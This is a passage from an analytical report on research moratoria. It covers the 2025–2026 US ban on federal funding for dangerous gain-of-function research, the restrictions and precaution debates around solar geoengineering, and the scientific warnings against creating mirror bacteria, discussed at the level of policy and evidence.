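The order followed five years of argument over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. By 2025 American intelligence agencies had reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. Advisers to the World Health Organization thought most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident without records that China had not shared.

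Much of the public dispute since then has added little evidence about the origin. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has argued for years that a collaboration between NIH and the Wuhan Institute of Virology caused the pandemic, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. In July 2026 Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute during the pandemic, declined to answer dozens of questions at a Republican-led Senate hearing, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself (AP, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*, 2026). Kennedy could hold his view, and Fauci could decline to answer, whether or not the virus came from a lab.

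The possible origins also support different policies. If researchers enhanced the virus and it escaped, that is a direct argument for restricting enhancement. If a natural virus infected a researcher in a laboratory or during fieldwork, that is an argument for making such work safer, and a ban on enhancement would not have helped. If the virus passed from an animal to someone with no connection to research, scientists need to learn more about animal viruses, which may mean doing more research on them.

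Analysts can use a disputed event in an estimate without settling the dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that the world had accumulated 10,000 laboratory-years of relevant work, and that Covid-19 was the only pandemic that an enhanced virus might have caused. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that one did can count Covid-19 as a tenth of an event, which gives a rate of one such pandemic per 100,000 laboratory-years. A person who puts the chance at 90% gets a rate of one per 11,000 or so. Their estimates of the future risk differ only ninefold, much less than those of Fouchier and his critics.

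The origin of Covid-19 matters less to the size of the risk of a laboratory pandemic than people suggest when they argue about it publicly. It has mattered a great deal to policy, though, because a possible laboratory origin made such a pandemic seem like something that might already have happened.

### The funding ban

The May 2025 order suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". Two days later, NIH announced its first steps in an *Implementation Update* (2025). A second *Implementation Update*, in June, covered ending or suspending projects. The University of Maine quotes the terms, under which NIH would end its support for such work by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in place.

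The White House had until 2 September 2025 to produce that policy and missed the deadline by more than ten months. The delay frustrated supporters of tighter rules. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for it. Rand Paul's Senate committee approved a bill, U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), that would create an independent board by law instead.

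The policy finally arrived in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that aims at any of seven outcomes, achieves one, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening the immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine
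- making it resist treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. It can apply to any pathogen, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. It does not cover purely computational work, such as using software to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved.

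Research that might produce one of the outcomes, but isn't expected to, goes to a single new review board. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and they come from law enforcement, ethics and public health as well as biology. They have 90 days to advise the funding agency on whether the work falls outside the ban. If researchers find during a project that their work may have come under the ban, they must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years.

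The ban mostly doesn't cover privately funded work. Institutions that take federal money must report such work once a year, but the government concedes that stopping it would require new legislation. The 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines had the same limitation, which matters more now because private companies do much more biology than they did then.

### The case for the ban and the case against

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous for their benefits to justify them anywhere. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, describes the policy as replacing several complex and subjective ones with one clear standard. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government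 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). He has also argued that funding agencies should no longer assess their own work.

That last argument is the government's best, because NIH both paid for this research and decided which of it needed a closer look. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in 2016, during the second pause, an informal NIH committee discussed whether planned coronavirus experiments in Wuhan needed stricter scrutiny and let them go ahead largely based on assumptions. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, so its account is not neutral, and the episode doesn't show that the experiments caused any harm. But an outside board, which physicists' critics also requested for colliders, would remove the conflict of interest regardless of how Covid-19 began.

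Most of the objections, however, are to the ban, which a board does not require. The American Society for Microbiology warned that prohibiting such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and better training. In Martonicz (2026), *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked which gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill.

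Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, telling the journal *Science* that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general, in a report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). She also pointed out that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The duty to stop and report partly addresses this problem. But the penalties also apply to people who fail to recognise that their work has crossed the policy's threshold, so a cautious scientist may prefer to study something else.

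The 2025 suspensions support her concern. NIH halted about 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few experts expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects used no pathogens and studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so even a short delay to a better treatment can cause deaths. The people harmed by that delay are much easier to identify than those the suspension might protect.

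In a related decision in 2025, NIH shut down a network of researchers who study emerging infections around the world, calling it "unsafe". Congress forced the agency to revive it for at least another year. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that the network's members may no longer hunt for new viruses in wildlife, which some of them consider part of its purpose. If Covid-19 came from an animal, this kind of research might give warning of the next such virus.

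Lipsitch has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, but he told *Science* that the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Much depends on how officials read a few phrases. Taken literally, the seven outcomes cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology. Research on how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, for example, could fall under the third. Only the condition about serious consequences for society narrows the list, and the policy sets no threshold for how likely those consequences must be. A footnote adds that officials should weigh the benefit of developing treatments and vaccines against the harm. Under this wording, a strict official could stop harmless work, and a lenient one could approve an experiment that Lipsitch would want stopped.

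Applicants also make the first decision about whether the ban applies to their own proposals. The board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which an applicant decides that it doesn't, which should deter careless answers. Audits won't help much if the applicant and the auditor honestly disagree about the risk, as Fouchier and Lipsitch do.

Guidance from the funding agencies was supposed to resolve some of this. The policy sets the deadline for that guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which passed on 17 November 2026. News reports had described mid-November as the policy's starting date. A week after the deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as a future change and recorded no guidance from NIH. The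 policy therefore does not appear to have taken full effect on time. Until the guidance and the board are both in place, the May 2025 suspension continues, and NIH is keeping the projects it flagged on hold, including those on tuberculosis.

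## Solar geoengineering: moratoria on a technology not yet deployed

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In its best-known form, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spread fine particles about 20 kilometres up. Nobody has yet done this on a scale that could change the climate.

Supporters of solar geoengineering, like those of gain-of-function research, want it as protection against something worse, in this case global warming. The UN Environment Programme expects warming to pass 1.5 °C in the next few years and perhaps to peak between 2.2 and 3.6 °C this century, according to *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French think tank Ifri. Both using and postponing solar geoengineering might be dangerous, whereas postponing Brookhaven's collider would have put nobody in physical danger.

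### What volcanoes show and what they leave out

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into droplets of sulphuric acid, which spread around the world and reflected sunlight. The Earth's surface cooled by up to half a degree Celsius over the next year or so, then warmed again as the droplets fell.

This natural analogue is better than most because it tested the basic mechanism at full scale. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, considers it clear from past events and many climate models that injection could start to lower global temperatures within months. But an eruption is a single pulse, and it leaves three large questions open.

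One unknown is what would happen under sustained use. The oceans take decades to adjust to a change in sunlight, so two years of shade are little guide to the effects of fifty. Particles would also behave differently if aircraft kept topping up the layer, because new droplets would collide with old ones and grow. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out sooner.

Regional effects are also uncertain. Cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall. In some regions, climate models disagree about whether rainfall would rise or fall. Pinatubo can't resolve the disagreement because it was one event and coincided with an El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that also shifts rainfall. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, September 2026) provides more detailed local projections, partly so that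 researchers can study how much uncertainty the added detail brings.

The third question is what would happen if injection stopped suddenly. The particles last a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so the warming that the particles had offset would return quickly. Suppose emissions warm the planet by 0.25 °C per decade, and particles injected by aircraft offset all of that warming for 40 years, a total of 1 °C. If injection then stopped and that 1 °C returned within ten years, on top of another 0.25 °C from continuing emissions, the planet would warm five times as fast as it would have without the scheme. Plants, animals and farmers would have much less time to adapt.

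The danger is a long stoppage after decades of heavy use, caused by a war, for example. A short interruption would matter less, since the particles would take months to thin out and somebody could restart the flights. The Pinatubo eruption is no guide to a long stoppage, because when its droplets fell out, the world returned only to roughly the temperature of two years earlier.

### Which restrictions bind anyone?

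Most of the restrictions on solar geoengineering have little or no legal force.

| Measure | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2010 | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except small controlled studies | Not binding |
| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Listed marine methods, so far only fertilising the ocean | Not in force |
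| Mexico's announcement, 2023 | Solar geoengineering experiments in Mexico | Depends on Mexican law to carry it out |
| Laws in Tennessee (2024), Florida and Louisiana (2025) | Releasing substances to alter weather, temperature or sunlight | Binding within each state |
| Proposed Non-Use Agreement | Public funding, outdoor experiments, patents, deployment and official support | None |

The 2010 decision is the broadest. The parties to the biodiversity convention invited governments to prevent any geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks had been properly considered. They exempted small studies in a controlled setting if researchers needed the data and had assessed the environmental effects beforehand. Opponents of geoengineering call the decision a de facto moratorium, though it is only an invitation and the United States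 has never ratified the convention.

The 2010 restriction also differs from the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which included plans to meet within months and to test the hazard. In 2010 the parties set no end date. They asked for reviews of what scientists already knew, but assigned nobody to gather the evidence that would justify lifting the restriction.

The London Protocol is a treaty on dumping at sea. Its 2013 amendment takes effect only once two thirds of the parties have accepted it, and only a handful have. If it took effect, it would bind only the countries that had accepted it, and it would not cover particles released in the stratosphere.

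In Mexico, Make Sunsets, a small American company that sells "cooling credits" to pay for its flights, launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide. According to Legal Planet's *Should there be a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering?* (2023), both supporters and opponents of geoengineering research condemned it, and the Mexican government quickly announced a ban.

American state bans on solar geoengineering are the clearest example of binding rules. In Florida, offenders face up to five years in prison. But a state can only stop launches from its own territory, and particles released elsewhere would still drift over it.

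A group of academics proposed the Non-Use Agreement in 2022. More than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed their open letter by January 2026, according to Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. African environment ministers have called for a non-use mechanism, and the European Parliament called for a non-use agreement in December 2023, as DSG's *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* recounts. Governments have not negotiated one, and the UN Environment Assembly has considered two milder resolutions on the subject but adopted neither.

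International law still limits what a country can do. Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, question the common claim that it leaves the field unregulated. For instance, all states have a duty to prevent significant environmental harm to others. That duty would matter a great deal if a country started cooling the planet, but it has little bearing on an experiment too small to harm anyone.

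### How SCoPEx ended, and what came after

Harvard researchers designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to be small. A balloon would release about a kilogram of mineral dust, then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that such a release is far less than one plane flight emits.

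The team planned a first flight from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected that nobody had consulted the Saami and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. In 2024 Harvard announced that it would not go ahead with the experiment.

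No law stopped SCoPEx, and there was a good case that it qualified for the exception in the 2010 decision. Its opponents worried mainly about where the research would lead, so making the experiment smaller or safer could not have satisfied them.

Other public projects have had similar problems. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up, after disputes over a patent application and the lack of rules for such tests. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, halted a University of Washington experiment that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier to study cloud brightening. The council did not know about the project until *The New York Times* wrote about it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

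Britain is now trying again through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body that is spending £56.8 million on research into climate cooling, including a few small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon will carry tiny amounts of mineral dust to between 15 and 22 kilometres and expose them to the stratosphere for up to a few weeks. The dust will stay in a box and return to a laboratory. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* lists the test as upcoming, with dates from 2026 to 2028. The test could show how sunlight and ozone change the dust, but not how a released plume spreads.

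Private companies have moved faster and disclosed less. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It describes its work as research and development, not deployment. It kept its particles secret until May 2026, when it released six studies showing that they are made of silica (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*).

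IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* reported that Stardust planned outdoor experiments as early as April 2026. SRM360's *Stardust* says the company appears to have done some outdoor work but lists the date, place and type as undisclosed, so it is unclear whether the planned experiments happened. The Harvard team gave opponents something to object to by publishing its plans and taking advice from an outside committee, while a company that announces nothing avoids such objections, at least for a while.

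### The precautionary case for non-use

In November 2026, days after the UN climate conference in Antalya failed to agree on its main decision, an international group of lawyers and scientists argued that precaution rules solar geoengineering out. Their argument, as the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents it, has three steps:

1. Precaution in international law ordinarily holds back an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
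2. Nobody can gather that evidence safely, because any programme large enough to provide it would impose the very risks it was meant to assess.
3. States should therefore commit themselves to no development, no outdoor experiments and no deployment. General research on the atmosphere and climate can continue.

The lead author, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh of the University of Amsterdam, adds that geoengineering would hide warming without addressing its cause, make it easier to go on emitting, and commit later generations to continuing the geoengineering.

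She had already set out much of the legal basis in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use*, a reply to UNEP. In 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed precaution as a guiding principle of the law on climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. If the same standard applied to solar geoengineering, the people who want to develop it would have to show that it was safe and governable.

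These were advisory opinions on states' climate obligations to one another and to their citizens. The researchers, several of whom also campaign for the Non-Use Agreement, drew the conclusion about non-use themselves. It is a serious legal argument, but no court has adopted it.

### The precautionary case for research

The people who first proposed solar geoengineering also saw it as a precaution. They hoped never to need it, but wanted it ready in case warming became catastrophic. On this view, unchecked warming is itself a grave and uncertain hazard, so it is cautious to learn about a possible remedy. UNEP's *Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification* (2026) found that the technology is not a viable response to climate change today, but treated research under international oversight as prudent.

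In *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, Davies and Vinders (2025) examine how the precautionary principle applies to geoengineering under European Union law. They note that decision-makers usually apply precaution when the existing situation is safe and somebody wants to add a risk. With geoengineering, both acting and not acting are risky. Research is normally recommended as a precaution, and they found no previous attempt to restrict it on precautionary grounds.

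They criticise two reports written for the European Commission for examining the risks of geoengineering but not the risk of lacking it in an emergency. Deep cuts in emissions would be the safest outcome, but governments may not make them. Europe could cut its own emissions and still suffer if other countries did not cut theirs.

Davies and Vinders think precaution requires decision-makers to survey the evidence on every option, including doing nothing, and then leaves them wide discretion. They do not conclude that it requires research. In their view, any decision must be open to review as evidence changes, so a permanent ban and an irrevocable commitment to build the technology would both be unlawful.

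### Where the two arguments part

The two sides of the solar geoengineering debate disagree about specific questions, and evidence could help answer some of them, although critics often say that precaution contradicts itself in cases like this.

They disagree about whether the comparison should include the harm from warming. Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues accept that warming is dangerous, but say this is a reason to cut emissions, not to take a second gamble with the climate. Davies and Vinders have the better argument here. Their opponents' answer would be good if governments had to choose between cutting emissions and geoengineering, but most advocates of research want geoengineering as a backstop in case the cuts fall short, and after Antalya it is hard to dismiss that possibility.

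The two sides also disagree about what small experiments can show. Davies and Vinders think researchers could start with harmless tests and scale up slowly. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist who worked with Wewerinke-Singh, says only full-scale deployment could reveal the effects on the climate and ecosystems.

The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, which supports research on injecting sulphur, gives each side some support. It estimates that small outdoor experiments would take four to eight years and reduce uncertainty about the cooling effect by about 25%. Studies of how the particles spread around the world would take four to 11 years, cost up to $1.14 billion, and reduce the uncertainty by about 66%. In the last phase, researchers would watch for unexpected effects once cooling had begun, so some questions would be answered only after deployment.

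A solar geoengineering test long and strong enough to reveal a change of a few percent in rainfall would be hard to distinguish from deployment. The Indian summer monsoon typically varies by about 10% from year to year. The error in an average over n years is then about 10%/√n, and a change stands out clearly only if it is about twice that error. Detecting a 5% change would take (2 × 10/5)² = 16 years of steady cooling, and detecting a 2% change would take 100 years. Even these estimates require researchers to know exactly what the average would have been without the test.

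Cramer is therefore right about regional rainfall. Researchers could still use small tests to answer narrower questions, such as how fast droplets grow or whether a mineral damages the ozone layer. A bad result on either question might rule out a material before anyone deployed it.

The hardest disagreement is about the political effects of research. Opponents fear that it will weaken the will to cut emissions, build up institutions that want to use the technology, and provoke conflict between countries. Davies and Vinders compare opposing research on these grounds to refusing to study a treatment for lung cancer in case people keep smoking. They think the law can take political risks into account, but that governments should first look for less restrictive remedies, such as keeping emissions targets legally separate from any geoengineering.

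Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the world will need solar geoengineering, and that having it ready would then avoid 1 °C of warming. Ignoring side effects, research would avoid an expected 0.1 °C of warming. If the prospect of a technical fix led governments to relax their emissions cuts enough to add more than 0.1 °C, the research would do more harm than good. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the expected benefit or the added warming.

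Research also cannot settle who would control the Earth's temperature. Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues' argument is strongest on this point, because better models will not make rival governments trust one another.

### Testing the rules against 2036

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has tried to examine that political problem directly. For Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), published in October, researchers consulted more than 250 policymakers, scientists and members of the public, along with 22 experts in a separate exercise. They wrote four scenarios set in 2036, which ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) summarises:

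- An international agreement on restraint comes under pressure.
- A company prepares a large outdoor test.
- Misinformation threatens to destabilise a research programme in the Arctic.
- One country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether it is true.

A government can use the scenarios, which are not forecasts, to test how a proposed rule would hold up in each. This is one of three exercises in the accompanying guide. The present restrictions would do badly. Countries could abandon the 2010 decision without breaking a treaty, and a company could launch from somewhere that has no ban. The exception for small studies would allow research in the Arctic but would not make local people trust it. If one country accused another, a moratorium without monitoring would give the accused no way to prove its innocence.

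Monitoring the atmosphere also does well by the same test. It would help countries both enforce a ban and supervise an experiment, so they could pay for it together without first agreeing on whether to use the technology. The Centre for Future Generations reached the same view.

In a related project, 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties in three two-day crisis simulations. They failed to agree on a framework in any of them. Players representing governments used the unclear distinction between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often overlooked the scientists in the room.

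Both exercises have limits. ARIA, which funds geoengineering research, paid for them. The scenarios also assume that emissions stay close to their current path, so they leave out a future in which rapid cuts make the technology unnecessary. Three simulations are too few to show that real negotiations would fail, but they reveal a weakness that negotiators could fix in advance by agreeing on where research ends.

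### Has restraint kept the option open?

Nobody has deployed stratospheric aerosols, but that is weak evidence that the moratoria work, because nobody has been ready to deploy them and no fleet of suitable aircraft exists. The restraint has at least kept countries from depending on continued injection, which would expose them to a sudden rebound in warming if injection stopped. Governments also remain free to decide whether to deploy.

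Some research on solar geoengineering has been delayed, mostly by public opposition rather than by the formal moratoria. Modelling has continued, but in late 2026 small outdoor experiments have barely begun. By Reflective's estimate, a programme of them started in 2021, when SCoPEx was due to fly, would have finished between 2025 and 2029. The delay so far is about five years, and it affects questions that account for perhaps a quarter of the uncertainty about cooling.

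That loss is small if nobody will consider using the technology before 2060, but much more serious if governments have to decide in 2036. Reflective's two outdoor phases would take eight to 19 years if run one after the other, so a programme starting now would finish between 2034 and 2045. Governments deciding in 2036 would not have the results unless the programme ran close to its fastest schedule.

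Interest in solar geoengineering is growing. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, by two participants who work on fair decision-making about the technology, describes pressure from some of those involved to do research faster and with fewer constraints. If public experiments remain stalled while private ones go ahead, governments may have to rely on evidence from companies that hope to sell them the particles.

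## Mirror bacteria: restricting an organism that does not exist

We would probably lose very little by giving up mirror bacteria, whereas postponing solar geoengineering could be harmful if warming becomes severe. Some of the biologists who once hoped to make a mirror bacterium now want nobody to try. They changed their minds at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed.

### Life with the opposite handedness

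Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form. On its own, the cell would work just like its ordinary counterpart. But living things digest, infect and attack one another using molecules that have to fit together, and mirror molecules often fit badly with ordinary ones.

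This poor fit makes individual mirror molecules useful. Enzymes break them down slowly and the immune system reacts to them only mildly, so a drug made from them can last longer in the body. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, writes in a *Nature* commentary that researchers are developing dozens of them as possible treatments for cancer and other diseases (Zhu, 2025).

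Some biologists wanted to go further and make a living mirror cell, partly out of curiosity and partly because it might manufacture such molecules. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for work towards synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Scientists had warned against the idea as early as 1992 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*), but nobody had analysed the danger thoroughly.

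### The warning of December 2024

A group of 38 scientists from ten countries published that analysis in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) concluded that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. The group included immunologists and ecologists, as well as biologists who had made creating one a long-term goal. Two members wrote in Think Global Health that it also included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Most of the group initially doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk.

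They set out their reasoning in a separate 299-page technical report. Its main steps are:

1. Mirror bacteria could grow outside a laboratory, because some nutrients have no handedness.
2. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise and destroy them. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify an invader.
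3. Ordinary bacteria often slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in might multiply until they killed the host, and they might do this in many species.
4. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them, so they could persist and spread in the environment.
5. Nobody could deploy drugs or other countermeasures across whole ecosystems, so the damage would be irreversible.

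Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they gave no probability. IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* reported that one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

They judged the organism to be at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts it 10 to 30 years away, at a cost of about half a billion dollars. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November 2026, still gives the same timeline.

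The group asked for an end to research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and asked funders to say publicly that they would not fund it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a few advanced precursors, such as a complete set of mirror genes. They recommended no new limits on mirror molecules for medicine, and wanted most research on building synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue.

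They rejected the Asilomar solution of weakening the organism so that it could not survive outside the laboratory. Weakened bacteria might escape through human error or evolve the ability to survive outside. Even if neither happened, other people could make mirror bacteria without the safeguards.

### From a warning to a funding bar

The Institut Pasteur in Paris held the first international conference on the subject in June 2025, and scientists met again in Manchester that September. At the end of that month, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a two-day workshop in Washington. By then, or soon afterwards, several American funders had confirmed that they would not support attempts to make mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

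*Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", and calls for governments to agree on red lines. A draft report from UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo told the Washington workshop that nobody could enforce such a moratorium.

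The U.S. Government's July 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research covers mirror organisms through a six-word footnote. The policy does not define "mirror organism", so it is unclear whether a cell with only some mirror parts would count. A researcher who thinks mirror bacteria would be harmless could also argue that they do not meet the policy's condition about serious consequences for society. According to 虎嗅网's translation of a *Science* report on the policy, no government had banned mirror life by law at the time.

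Many of the meetings share an organiser, which makes them weaker evidence of a consensus than the same number of separately organised meetings would be. Scientists who wrote the warning advise a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the Washington workshop and has sponsored other sessions. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva, adds that public agencies paid for the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been associated with the effort to warn about the danger. But sceptics spoke at the Washington workshop, and its proceedings record wide disagreement about the danger.

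### Is it too early for a ban?

Zhu is the most prominent critic of early restrictions. He agrees that nobody should create molecules or organisms that could endanger people or the environment, but he objects to limiting basic research now. Biologists can't yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and he expects a mirror cell to be much harder. He argues that if a danger this distant justifies a moratorium, so would dangers in physics, chemistry and computer science. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

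Zhu would instead update the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when somebody first assembles an ordinary cell that can reproduce. He thinks governments would still have time after that to prevent a harmful mirror organism. In the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this adaptive approach. They see few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

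Zhu's checkpoint is a better warning sign than the RAND team allows, because biologists would almost certainly announce reaching it. But the regulation that would have to follow could be too slow. The White House took 14 months to replace its rules on gain-of-function research, and the London Protocol's amendment on ocean geoengineering is still not in force after 13 years. Zhu does not say how long it would take to get from an ordinary synthetic cell to a mirror one. Unless it would take well over a decade, governments that want a treaty should start work on it before the checkpoint is reached.

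He also compares a moratorium to banning alternating current before cities had electricity. But a badly wired house endangers the people in or near it, and somebody can switch off the power, whereas mirror bacteria might spread everywhere with no way to recall them.

Charo also argued that a moratorium with no stated conditions for ending it is a veiled call for prohibition. Adamala and colleagues would reconsider if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, but they did not say which results would be compelling.

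### Testing the steps without making the organism

The warning depends on a chain of inferences with five steps, all of which must hold for the worst outcome to occur. If the steps are independent, a sceptic who gives each one a 1 in 10 chance would put the chance of an escaped mirror bacterium causing a global catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. Someone who gives each step an even chance would put it at 1 in 32.

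The steps are not independent, however, because several depend on the same molecular mismatch. If the mismatch lets mirror bacteria evade immune systems, it is more likely to let them evade predators too. It would also make feeding harder, since many natural nutrients have a handedness that the bacteria could not easily use.

Researchers have examined the second step most closely, and it looks less certain than the summary above suggests. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some ordinary bacteria have coats made of mirror amino acids, and that a vaccine based on the coat of the anthrax bacterium produced antibodies against it. Wang (2026), in *Beyond the immune system*, reported that mice also made antibodies to fragments of mirror protein, though nobody has shown that these antibodies would protect an animal. Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror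 molecules*, listed several defences that might still work, but suggested that infections could resemble those in people with severe immune deficiencies. Such people can die of infections that others barely notice, so a partial immune response offers only limited reassurance.

Researchers can learn more without making a mirror bacterium. If everything in an experiment is replaced by its mirror image, the chemistry stays the same. An ordinary bacterium living on mirror nutrients should therefore grow just as well as a mirror bacterium living on ordinary ones. *Microbial Primer* recommends growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients as a guide to how mirror bacteria would fare in the wild. Immunologists can also expose animals or cultured tissue to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

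Other work uses computers. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* found that antibiotics bind less strongly to the mirror versions of their targets. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reached the slightly more hopeful conclusion that drugs and vaccines would give limited protection.

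Strong evidence against any one of the first four steps would make the worst case much less likely. For instance, the first step would fail if ordinary bacteria starved on mirror versions of everything available in blood and soil. But this result would have to hold for many kinds of bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues note that some common ones grow well on nutrients without handedness. The later steps are harder to check because experiments on separate molecules can't show how a new organism would affect a forest or an ocean.

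A natural analogue would help with these later steps. Most scientists think there are no natural mirror microbes on Earth, but nobody has ruled out that some arose separately from known life. Finding some would show that ordinary life can coexist with at least one kind of mirror life, but failing to find any would prove little, since they might never have arisen. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (October 2026) proposes a way to detect mirror organisms from the light their molecules give off. The method could also provide early warning of an escape.

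### Why agreement came early

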